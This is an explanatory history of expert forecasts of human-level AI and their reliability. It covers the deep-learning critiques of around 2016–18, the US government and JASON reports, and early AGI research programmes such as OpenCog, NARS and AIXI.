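Some respondents think human-level machines will never exist, which makes it hard to calculate an average date. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the date for a 50 percent chance of such machines, because only seven people answered "never", but 28 did so for a 90 percent chance. If all 170 respondents answered the 90 percent question, the published median of 2075 is the middle of 142 dates. Counting "never" as later than any date would move the median from about the 71st earliest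 answer to about the 85th, so 2075 is probably too early.

The 2016 questionnaire had no box for "never", and the gamma curve fitted to a person's answers always approaches 100 percent, however sceptical the person. In 2023 some people wrote "never" anyway, and Grace and colleagues entered it as 100 million years. By Adamczewski's figures, the mean answer for an even chance of full automation was then about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The averaged curve avoids this distortion, because someone who answers "never" adds nothing to it at any date of interest.

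### Are AI researchers good at predicting AI?

Even a perfect survey of opinion would not show that the opinion was right. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level machines. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single date. The dates varied widely, and the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also tested the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it. Their most damaging conclusion was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

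That conclusion was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

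| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but AI researchers outside the AGI movement seem to have been less likely than AGI researchers and futurists to predict that AGI would arrive soon. This doesn't show that their predictions were more accurate.

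Published predictions also differ from surveys as evidence. According to AI Impacts, they are probably biased towards early dates, both because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and because optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Surveys avoid only the second bias. When a source reported the opinions of many experts, Armstrong recorded only the median, as he explained in the blog post *AI timeline predictions*, so a poll of dozens of researchers counted no more than one person's prediction.

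Research on forecasting in general gives little reason to trust experts' dates. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded from case studies that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. AI researchers also cannot learn from their mistakes when the outcomes they forecast are decades away.

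Skilled forecasters' answers also depend on the wording of the question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a later forecasting tournament that included "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. They gave advanced AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060 under one definition and a 13 percent chance by 2070 under another.

Grace and colleagues gave two reasons for taking their respondents seriously anyway. First, although individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular. AI performance in games and computer vision had shown similar trends, which researchers could use in their forecasts. Second, pooling many people's predictions often gives a much better forecast than asking one person picked at random.

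The argument from pooling is sound for one kind of error. Suppose each person's forecast is

Yᵢ = T + b + eᵢ,

where T is the true date, b is an error that everyone shares and eᵢ is that person's own. In a large group the individual errors tend to cancel, and the average approaches T + b. The shared error stays however many people answer. An effect of wording is a shared error, and so is a mistaken assumption common to the whole field. A larger survey measures the field's opinion more precisely without necessarily getting closer to the truth.

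### Which findings hold up

The single dates are the surveys' least reliable results. The date 2061 depends on which of two nearly equivalent questions researchers answered, what form the question took, and how the answers were combined. The pooled date of 2040 from the 2012–13 poll depends heavily on who came to two meetings in Oxford.

The early end of the 2016 forecast is fragile too. The 10 percent chance of HLMI within nine years comes from the averaged curve and does not represent what the typical researcher believed. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median estimate for HLMI within ten years was only 1 percent.

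Comparisons between groups that answered the same question are more reliable, because an error shared by both groups largely cancels out. One example is the gap between researchers who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America. In 2023, those who had studied in Asia still gave earlier dates than everyone else, but by only 11 years.

The stability of opinion between 2016 and 2019 also looks real, because answers to these questions do change when researchers' opinions change, even though the questions are vague. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for machines that can do every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

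The milestones mostly came in roughly the same order whether people named years or gave probabilities. Proving publishable theorems, matching the best Putnam entrants and writing a bestseller came at or near the end in both cases. The Go task was an exception. People naming years expected it fairly soon, while people giving probabilities thought it about as unlikely within twenty years as writing a bestseller.

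Wording explains only part of the wide disagreement among researchers. In 2023, among people who answered the same question about when full automation would have a 50 percent chance of happening, about 15 percent said 20 years or less and about 15 percent said 200 years or more. However Grace and colleagues worded their question in 2016, the median respondent gave machines less than a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at everything before the 2050s.

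## Why did most researchers think general AI was decades away?

The surveys recorded when researchers expected general AI but few of their reasons, which appear in longer papers of the time. Some of the most detailed reasons came from people who thought deep learning was a real advance. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues compared how neural networks and people learn, hoping to improve the networks. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had criticised neural networks since the 1990s, was harsher. His paper *Deep Learning* (2018) listed ten weaknesses, but he too wanted to keep the method as one tool among many.

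### Learning from few examples

*Frostbite* was one of the 49 Atari games in DeepMind's 2015 experiment. The player has to build an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, avoid birds and polar bears, and get inside before time runs out. DeepMind trained its network on 200 million frames of the game, or about 924 hours of play, but the network scored less than a tenth as many points as a professional tester who had practised for about two hours.

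Later versions did far better but learned slowly. Lake and colleagues gave these figures for one of them:

| Hours of play | Share of the tester's score |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | about 1.5 percent |
| 2 | under 3.5 percent |
| 116 | 19 percent |
| 231 | 46 percent |
| End of training | 83 percent |

Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, then tried the game. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes of practice they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, against the tester's average of 4,335. Their test was informal, but a difference of hundreds of hours in practice time is large enough to detect without a precise experiment.

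Handwriting allowed a more careful comparison of networks with people. By 2012 the best networks misread only 0.2 percent of handwritten digits, close to human performance, after training on 6,000 examples of each digit. Lake and two other colleagues tested how well people and networks recognised a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet after seeing it only once. People made errors 4 percent of the time, and the best networks made errors 23 percent of the time, even after the networks had practised on five other alphabets. With thirty alphabets to practise on, the networks' error rate was still two to three times that of people. Lake's team also gave the critics a working alternative to deep learning, though only for letters. Their program represented each letter as a series of pen strokes, and it matched people after practising on only five alphabets.

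People can also learn from a definition, without any examples. Marcus made up the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 but under 21, and anyone who reads this knows at once whether they have one. Deep learning had no mechanism for this.

### Using old knowledge on new tasks

In the Atari game *Breakout*, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a popular video, DeepMind's system "realizes" after four hours of training that the best tactic is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus objected that the system had no idea what a tunnel or a wall was. Researchers at the company Vicarious had tested a newer DeepMind system on slightly altered versions of the game. It failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen.

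Lake and colleagues made a similar point about goals. Someone who can play *Frostbite* can also try to lose as quickly as possible, or to beat a friend by only a few points to avoid embarrassing them, but DeepMind's network would have needed retraining for each new goal. Researchers had made some progress on this problem. One network learned 13 games by imitating expert networks, and then needed only one or two million frames to reach scores on a new game that would otherwise have taken four or five million. Two million frames is about nine hours of play, but Lake and colleagues found informally that people could reach such scores in minutes.

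Marcus thought many of these failures had a common cause, which he had demonstrated with a simple experiment in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number from input to output. The networks received each number in binary, with one unit for each digit, so 14 was 1110 and 15 was 1111. He trained them only on even numbers. They copied those correctly, along with some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network would answer 14.

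The training rule explains why. After each example, the program changes a weight w by

Δw = −η δ x,

where x is the signal arriving through that connection, δ measures the error at the receiving unit and η is a small constant. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input unit was off in every training example. Its x was always zero, and the weights leading from it never changed. Meanwhile the last output unit was right every time it stayed off, so it learned to stay off. A person shown the same examples would probably guess that the rule was "copy the number", but nothing in the training led the network to that rule.

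Marcus concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond the range those examples cover. His networks were tiny by later standards, though he reported that adding units and layers did not help. The obvious remedy is to train on odd numbers too. Much of the argument about general AI was over whether that remedy would work for everything else, or whether the world would always contain too much that the training data lacked.

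### Common sense and causes

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected questions that people answer easily without ever having practised them, such as whether a polyester shirt would work in a salad, or whether pushing a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to answer them with deep learning. The systems that did best at reading tests mostly had to find an answer already stated in the text. They did much worse when they had to combine the text with things that every reader knows.

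Marcus also argued that deep learning finds correlations but has no built-in way to represent causes. For example, children with larger vocabularies tend to be taller, because children learn words as they grow. A network could easily use height to predict vocabulary, but the correlation alone does not show whether making a child taller would improve the child's vocabulary.

Lake and colleagues thought the main difference between networks and people was that people learn by building models of how the world works. Infants already expect objects to be solid and to go on existing, and they understand that other people have goals. This knowledge makes new tasks much easier. A person playing *Frostbite* who sees a polar bear following the character around the screen can work out that the bear is dangerous without the character dying several hundred times.

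JASON, the panel of scientists advising the Defense Department, saw little progress towards general AI. It used a street scene to illustrate the common sense that neural networks lacked. A network could outline one person in the picture, estimate another's posture and recognise that a third was playing an accordion, but it could not discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the musician's tip bag. JASON wrote that a large enough set of data on human activities might one day allow deep learning to discuss that question plausibly.

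### Strange mistakes

Networks also made mistakes that no person would make. JASON cited an example from work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that looked like random noise. A person would still see the same panda, but the network labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

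The pattern was not random. The researchers had calculated which small change to each pixel would do most to push the network towards the wrong answer. The simplest case is a single unit that multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If someone raises every pixel with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε, and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, the total changes by

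ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values. Changing each one by an amount too small to see can change the total a great deal.

Marcus listed other cases in which networks had mistaken a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, and a parking sign covered in stickers for a well-stocked refrigerator. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had found something similar with text when they tested sixteen systems that answered questions about a passage. Adding an irrelevant sentence to each passage reduced the systems' average accuracy from 75 to 36 percent. For a question about which quarterback had won a Super Bowl, the added sentence was about an invented player in an invented game.

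Although people make mistakes too, these errors mattered because they suggested that the networks were not using the features people use, and because engineers could not predict where they would happen. JASON thought the problem might be very hard to fix. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, and nobody can check its response to every possible input. According to Marcus, researchers had known about the problem for four years and had found no robust solution.

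### Games and open-ended work

The critics did not think that victories at Go showed much about the prospects for general AI. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise by playing against itself as many times as computing power allows. Marcus contrasted this with problems whose answers are in no training set, such as how to free a rope caught in the spokes of a bicycle, or whether to study mathematics or neuroscience. Systems trained on past data can also fail when the world changes. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches, worked well at first but completely missed the peak of the 2013 season.

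The White House's National Science and Technology Council did not expect narrow systems to lead to general AI. In its October 2016 report on AI, the council wrote that each application seemed to need its own methods and that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little progress. It warned that it was "tempting but incorrect" to see a machine succeed at one task and imagine it succeeding at many.

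In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the general attitude more openly than most. He acknowledged that neural networks had automated tasks that had defeated the field for decades. But he wrote that "mainstream scientific intuition" made it hard to accept that a method with no explicit modelling or sophisticated reasoning could be enough for human-level intelligence. The paper opens with a remark by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of the mathematics of causation, that eagles and snakes see better than any laboratory machine but cannot build a telescope.

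The experiments with *Frostbite*, pandas and reading tests measured the systems of the day. They could not show what much larger systems would do, so researchers had to rely on their intuitions about what intelligence requires.

### The case for more data and computing power

Many people who worked on deep learning thought differently. JASON summarised their beliefs as a "dogma" that one should use very deep networks, train them on as much data as possible, and build in few assumptions, because the network would find whatever structure it needed. On this view, an engineer designing an autopilot should not program in the laws of aerodynamics, because with enough data it would be more efficient to let the network discover them.

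Andrew Ng, one of the best-known advocates of deep learning, wrote in 2016 that if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it now or in the near future. Marcus thought even this was hype, because people can understand a sentence in under a second and machines could not do so reliably. Ng was not forecasting general AI, since his rule covered only tasks that take less than a second of thought.

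People who had read drafts of the paper by Lake and colleagues replied more directly. One reviewer argued that the *Frostbite* comparison was unfair because the network started with nothing, while the human player had spent years solving related problems. Some advocates of deep learning added that people also benefit from evolution, which is in effect an enormous amount of training before birth. On this view, a network that first trained on a comparable range of experience might learn new tasks as quickly as a person.

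Lake and colleagues agreed that people never start from scratch, and said that this was their point. They doubted that ordinary training could give a neural network the same head start. Some researchers agreed that the networks of 2016 lacked this head start, but hoped that training could provide it, given far more data, richer tasks and far more computing power than anyone had tried. Lake and colleagues sympathised with this hope and thought it deserved further work, but were "not sure it is a realistic one". Training adjusts the weights of a network whose structure engineers have already fixed, whereas evolution also changed the structure of the brain. If intelligence depends on having the right structure, more data might never be enough.

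Those who expected larger networks to bring further progress could point to recent results. In the ImageNet contest, the winning networks had grown from 7 layers in 2012 to 152 in 2015, while the error rate had fallen below that of humans. On *Frostbite* itself, successors to DeepMind's first network had gone from under 10 percent of the tester's score to 96 percent by 2016. There was also a clear reason to expect more, since JASON reported that larger networks with larger training sets were more accurate, and that computing power was the main limit on the size of both. Training time is roughly proportional to the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both takes four times as much computing. Engineers at the time limited themselves to networks they could train within two weeks on 8 to 16 GPUs. Faster chips, or more of them, would raise that limit.

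Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, wanted to address the shortage of labelled examples by having networks learn from unlabelled data. A network could, for example, try to predict the next frame of a video, with the actual frame as the correct answer. Marcus thought this was useful but would not solve the deeper problems. He expected such systems to still need huge amounts of data, and saw no progress in them towards open-ended reasoning.

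The sceptics could point to the failed transfer tests, and by the end of 2017 they could also quote people inside the field. François Chollet, a Google researcher who had written a popular deep learning library, said that progress had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech. Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the training method he had helped to develop. According to Axios, he thought entirely new methods would probably be necessary. His worry was mainly about the need for labelled data, which he was already trying to avoid.

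Marcus, like Lake and colleagues, thought something important was missing, but none of them said when machines would reach human level. A forecast of decades also required an estimate of how long it would take to find what was missing and make it work. The researchers who advised the National Science and Technology Council said there was "no clear path toward General AI" and that major advances in computer science had typically taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If the key ideas did not yet exist, general AI before the 2030s would have required unusual luck.

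Deep learning's slow rise supports this estimate, but it can also support the opposite view. The long wait ended when data and fast chips became available, without any new theory of intelligence. The Council noted that the pace of improvement after 2010 had surprised experts. If the remaining obstacles could also be overcome mostly with more data and computing power, the past delay would be a poor guide to the length of the next one.

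### How the view became official advice

Stanford's AI100 panel was the first of the main expert groups to report, in September 2016. Most of its seventeen members were AI researchers, such as Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, but it also included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, or was likely to in the near future. JASON called the report a "consensus effort", but the consensus was only among the panel's members. The report's claim was also fairly modest, since it only looked ahead to 2030.

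The White House consulted far more people. Between May and July 2016 its science office held five public workshops with universities and other partners. More than 2,000 people attended, and the office's request for written comments drew 161 responses. A subcommittee of officials from across the government then wrote the report, which the National Science and Technology Council published on October 12. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. According to the report, the consensus of "the private-sector expert community" was that general AI would not be achieved for "at least decades", and the Council's technology committee agreed.

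It is unclear how the officials determined that there was a consensus. The footnote to that sentence cites no poll and gives the range of expert opinion as "from 2030 to centuries from now", which is wide for a consensus and begins only 14 years after the report. The rest of the footnote is about past overoptimism, including Herbert Simon's prediction about chess and early promises about machine translation.

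The report did cite a poll elsewhere, by Müller and Bostrom, in which half of respondents gave human-level AI at least even odds by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the covering letter's claim that general AI was very unlikely by 2036. The poll's looser definition and its many respondents from AGI meetings explain part of the difference. The machine learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that summer were closer to the White House view, with a median estimate of a 10 percent chance within 20 years. The letter was therefore a reasonable account of what a typical researcher thought, but it didn't show how many disagreed.

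It was also more confident than the report's own evidence on forecasting justified. The Council cited a large review of past technology forecasts, in which those made more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, collected excerpts from some of the written comments the officials received in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about the prospects of superintelligent AI. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional body, wrote that most experts agreed that AI worked well only in specialised domains, and that superhuman, broadly intelligent behaviour was "decades away and might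 never be realized". Both were writing about machines that surpass people, which is a higher bar than matching them, so their comments are weaker evidence about human-level AI than they first appear.

President Obama expressed much the same view in an interview with *Wired*. He said general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that, if it came at all, people would be able to see it coming over "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are".

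The Council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the worries were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for research on more distant ones. MIRI, which took the long-term worries much more seriously than most researchers did, still found the recommendations reasonable.

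The officials had also asked researchers how the government would know if general AI was getting closer. Some suggested watching for a single system that could do a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that did all the routine housework as well as a person. Others suggested looking for one method that replaced several specialised ones. A third group named specific technical problems, most often transfer learning. For example, a system that had learned to translate English into Spanish could then learn much faster to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. Lake and Marcus said AI lacked these same abilities.

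JASON worked on a smaller scale, hearing from 17 people over three days in June and July 2016. An office in the Defense Department had asked it whether recent advances in AI amounted to progress on general intelligence. Nine of the speakers came from universities, seven from the Defense Department and other government agencies, and one, Peter Norvig, from Google. Several had thought hard about general intelligence, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and John Laird of the University of Michigan, who worked on general models of the mind. JASON's members wrote their own conclusions and stated that the speakers were not responsible for them.

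The Defense Department asked JASON whether there had been the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way. JASON answered "Generally speaking, no," because progress was still happening one domain at a time. It said AI was in the middle of a revolution, but saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and recommended that the Department keep its spending on AGI modest. JASON did not give a date for general AI, and its judgement was about the current direction of research more than about what would happen by 2040 or 2050.

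JASON and the critics of deep learning agreed less about what to do next. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. JASON also favoured hybrid systems, but its list of areas that did not seem ready for rapid progress included direct computation on complex symbolic data. It admitted that "a lively argument could be had" over the list.

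### Enthusiasm for narrow AI

The official reports were still hopeful about AI. The National Science and Technology Council described traffic systems that had cut waiting times, energy use and emissions by up to 25 percent in some places. In a US Navy test, recruits who learned to run computer systems from a digital tutor often outperformed Navy experts with seven to ten years of experience. In a study of detecting cancer in images of lymph node cells, an AI system was wrong 7.5 percent of the time and a human pathologist 3.5 percent of the time, but together they were wrong only 0.5 percent of the time. Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was too little of it.

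JASON called the period a "golden age" of AI, and may have been too enthusiastic about some narrow systems. It wrote in its summary that policy was now holding back self-driving cars more than technology was. But in a later chapter on military vehicles, it wrote that self-driving cars were only now becoming acceptable in easy conditions, and that the military would need at least another decade of difficult work. The obstacle was the number of slightly unusual situations, such as old lane markings after roadworks or a rubbish bin blowing across the road. Marcus thought that if driverless cars disappointed people after so many promises, the whole field might face another AI winter.

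Bill Hibbard, who wrote the 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, had the opposite complaint. His *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) objected to the government's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that because the mind has a physical basis, technology will inevitably produce brains as good as ours and then better ones, which will do every job better and more cheaply than people. He suspected that the officials knew this and had played it down to avoid alarming the public. He thought this led them to make only weak recommendations about openness, when in his view the public had a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system.

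Hibbard gave no evidence that the officials had hidden their real opinion, and the comments they received suggest that they were repeating what the professional societies had told them. His criticism that the report gave little space to what general AI would mean if it came was better supported. But his argument from the physical basis of the mind shows only that such machines are possible, which most researchers already accepted, and he offered no date of his own in place of "at least decades".

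## What were the AGI research programmes, and how far did they stand from the rest of the field?

Several dozen groups, most of them tiny, were trying to build general AI while government advisers were reporting that nobody knew a clear path to it. Their members shared the goal of the field's founders and thought everyone else had given it up too soon.

### The name and the movement

The term "artificial general intelligence" spread because of a book title. In about 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur trained in mathematics, was editing a collection of papers with his colleague Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title was "Real AI". He knew this was too controversial, so he emailed friends for better ideas. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", which Goertzel did not love but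 preferred to the alternatives. He avoided "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, partly because it implied that everyone else was building "weak AI".

Peter Voss, who founded a company to build AGI, remembered it differently, telling an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg had settled on the name together. Goertzel learned some years later that a Maryland researcher, Mark Gubrud, had already used the phrase in 1997. Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) appeared at the end of November 2006, a year later than Goertzel recalled. It opens with a complaint from Marvin Minsky that AI had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

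About 40 researchers attended a first AGI workshop in 2006. Annual AGI conferences began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. Pei Wang of Temple University, one of the movement's main organisers, explains in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction he still updates, that the group set these up because mainstream AI did not accept its approach. The separation was never complete. Andrew Ng, the deep learning advocate, recalled in a letter also titled *Artificial General Intelligence* that he had helped organise a workshop on human-level AI at the NIPS conference in the same period, and that the subject was controversial.

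In a 2012 collection of papers, the movement's founders set out what they thought had gone wrong in the field. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, accepted that early attempts at general intelligence, including the General Problem Solver of the 1950s and Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, had failed. Researchers had reacted by turning to specific problems they could define and measure. Wang and Goertzel did not dismiss the practical results, but argued that decades of theorems and experiments on narrow problems had brought no clear progress towards a thinking machine, and that the field had split into parts nobody could put back together. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, made the same complaint about cognitive science.

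Most AGI researchers therefore believed that combining narrow systems could not produce general intelligence. The White House's advisers said much the same in 2016 and concluded that general AI was far away. The AGI researchers concluded instead that someone should start designing whole minds.

They used "general" to describe a machine's potential to learn, not an ability to solve every problem. Wang and Goertzel had written in 2007 that an AGI would have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". A person who has never played chess or repaired a boiler is general in this sense, because they could learn to do either.

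### Cognitive architectures

**Cognitive architectures** were the largest family of AGI designs. A cognitive architecture is a plan for a whole mind. It specifies what kinds of memory the mind has, how it represents knowledge and how its parts work together. Programmers then add knowledge, or the system learns it, without changing the plan.

Several of these projects were much older than the term AGI. Soar, led by John Laird of the University of Michigan, stores its skills as if-then rules. On each cycle, every rule that fits the current situation can propose an action. If the rules do not settle what to do, Soar creates a smaller goal of resolving the deadlock, works on that, and saves the result as a new rule. For example, a robot that has worked out which of two corridors leads to the kitchen will have a rule for it next time. ACT-R, from Carnegie Mellon University, also uses rules, but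 its developers mainly wanted to explain human thought. They test it by giving people and the program the same task and comparing the results.

Goertzel's own project, OpenCog, was more ambitious. It was built around a shared memory, a large network whose nodes could stand for objects, ideas or small programs. Each item had numbers for how likely it was to be true and how much attention it currently deserved. Several very different methods worked on this network at once. One used probabilistic logic to draw uncertain conclusions, another evolved small programs by keeping and varying the ones that did best, and a third moved attention towards items that had recently been useful.

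Goertzel and his colleagues hoped for "cognitive synergy", in which each method helps the others when they get stuck. For example, a logic program quickly faces more possible inferences than it can follow, the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill blamed in 1973 for AI's failures. In OpenCog, the attention system would narrow down which inferences to follow. If the logic had no rule linking two facts, the evolutionary method could search for a pattern that linked them, and the logic could then help select which patterns were worth testing.

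OpenCog's developers hypothesized that their design, fully built and run on a reasonably large network of computers, would reach human-level intelligence and eventually go beyond it. They began with simple characters in virtual worlds and experiments with a small humanoid robot. These were weak tests of the hypothesis. If the benefits of synergy appear only when all the parts work well together, a half-built system may perform badly even if the design is right, so an outsider can't tell from poor performance whether the design is wrong.

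### Reasoning without enough knowledge or time

Wang took almost the opposite approach with NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. He wanted to use a single method of reasoning for everything, including learning and planning. In a 2006 symposium paper, he argued that AI should study general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment and can work with insufficient knowledge and resources. People are always in this position, since they have to act before they know everything relevant and never have time to think through everything they do know.

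Ordinary logic starts from axioms that it treats as certain. In NARS every belief comes from experience, and new experience can change it. Each belief has two numbers. If w is the number of relevant observations and w⁺ is the number that support the belief, then in the simplest version

frequency = w⁺ / w and confidence = w / (w + 1).

If the system has seen one swan, which was white, its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After ten swans, nine of them white, the frequency falls to 0.9 and the confidence rises to 0.91. Confidence can approach 1 but never reach it, so the system can always revise the belief in light of new evidence.

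When NARS chains two beliefs together, the conclusion is weaker than the beliefs behind it. The system multiplies the two frequencies to get the conclusion's frequency, and multiplies both frequencies and both confidences to get its confidence. From the beliefs that Tweety is a bird (frequency 1, confidence 0.9) and that birds fly (frequency 0.9, confidence 0.9), it derives that Tweety flies with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.73. A long chain of reasoning therefore soon leads to conclusions with very low confidence.

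NARS handles limited time by giving every question and belief a priority. It uses most of its processing time on high-priority items and gradually drops those it does not use. It can give its best answer so far when one is needed, and improve it later if time allows.

In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* on the 2012–13 poll, Wang wrote that AGI would not necessarily match people in most professions, the ability the surveys asked about, because its experience would be very different from a human's and it would therefore solve different problems. He believed that AGI was achievable, "but not in the form as many people assume today".

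### AIXI, the mathematical ideal

Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, ignored the limits that Wang thought essential and asked what a perfectly intelligent agent would do with unlimited computing power. His answer, AIXI, is a mathematical definition and cannot run on any computer.

At each step, the agent performs an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It knows nothing about its world at the start. Hutter combined two older ideas to define its best choice. An agent that knows how likely each possible world is can use decision theory to maximise its expected reward. Hutter took those likelihoods from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which treats every computer program as a possible world and gives shorter programs more weight.

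In words, AIXI considers every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far, given the actions it took. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then works out how much future reward each possible plan would earn under each program, adds up the weighted rewards, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest total. The value of a plan p is

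V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q),

where the sum covers every program q that fits the past, ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and R(p, q) is the future reward that plan p would earn if q were the real world. A "plan" here includes what to do in response to each possible observation.

Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter gets eight times the weight. Plan A earns 1 point in the shorter program's world and nothing in the other, so its score is 8. Plan B earns nothing in the first world and 10 points in the second, so its score is 10, and AIXI chooses B. AIXI gives simpler explanations more weight, but it will act on a complicated one when enough reward depends on it.

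Hutter argued that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but admitted that it had a "major drawback", which was that nobody can compute it. There are infinitely many programs to check, and no general method can tell whether a given program will ever finish producing its output. He therefore defined a limited version that considers only programs up to a certain length and runs each for a fixed time. This version is computable but far too slow to be practical, because there are about 10³⁰ programs of just 100 bits, the length of two short English words.

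Still, researchers can approximate AIXI. In 2011 Hutter and four colleagues published a version that learned noughts and crosses and a simplified *Pac-Man* from observations and rewards alone. Two of those colleagues, Joel Veness and David Silver, later worked at DeepMind.

Goertzel placed his own kind of work between AIXI and narrow AI. In a talk (Goertzel, 2007), he said there was "distressingly little" research on practical general systems. He said they were harder to build than narrow systems and harder to analyse mathematically than a totally general one like AIXI.

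### Copying the brain

**Whole brain emulation** means running a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer. Scientists would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would trace every nerve cell and connection through the images. Programmers would then add a model of how each type of cell responds to signals, and run the simulation. If the copy were accurate enough, it should think as the original did.

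Copying a brain is attractive because it wouldn't require a theory of intelligence, but the engineering is daunting. Pictures of a single human brain would fill about a billion terabytes at one byte per point, if each point measured 5 nanometres across and each slice were 50 nanometres thick. It was also unclear how much detail a copy would need. Wang warns in his introduction that some biological details may be neither possible nor necessary to reproduce. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 nerve cells, but thirty years later nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does.

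Some of the largest sums nevertheless went to this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Presentation on AI Risk Status*, an undated slide deck apparently from about 2014, puts the European Union's funding for the Human Brain Project at €1.1 billion and gives the project's aim as simulating a complete human brain on supercomputers. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had started both that project and an earlier one, Blue Brain, in Lausanne. Much of the interest in them was medical, so it is debatable how far they belonged to the AGI movement.

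Some people in the field were very optimistic about learning from the brain without copying all of it. Hiroshi Yamakawa, of Fujitsu's laboratories, said in a comment on the 2012–13 poll that scientists already knew the basic algorithms for more than half of the brain regions involved in higher thought. He guessed they would find the rest by 2019 and that high-level machine intelligence would arrive between 2017 and 2025.

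### DeepMind and OpenAI

Two companies shared the movement's goal but used mainstream methods. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI. Their stated aim was to "solve intelligence". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit. The founders wrote in their announcement that AI might eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that they wanted it to benefit humanity as a whole.

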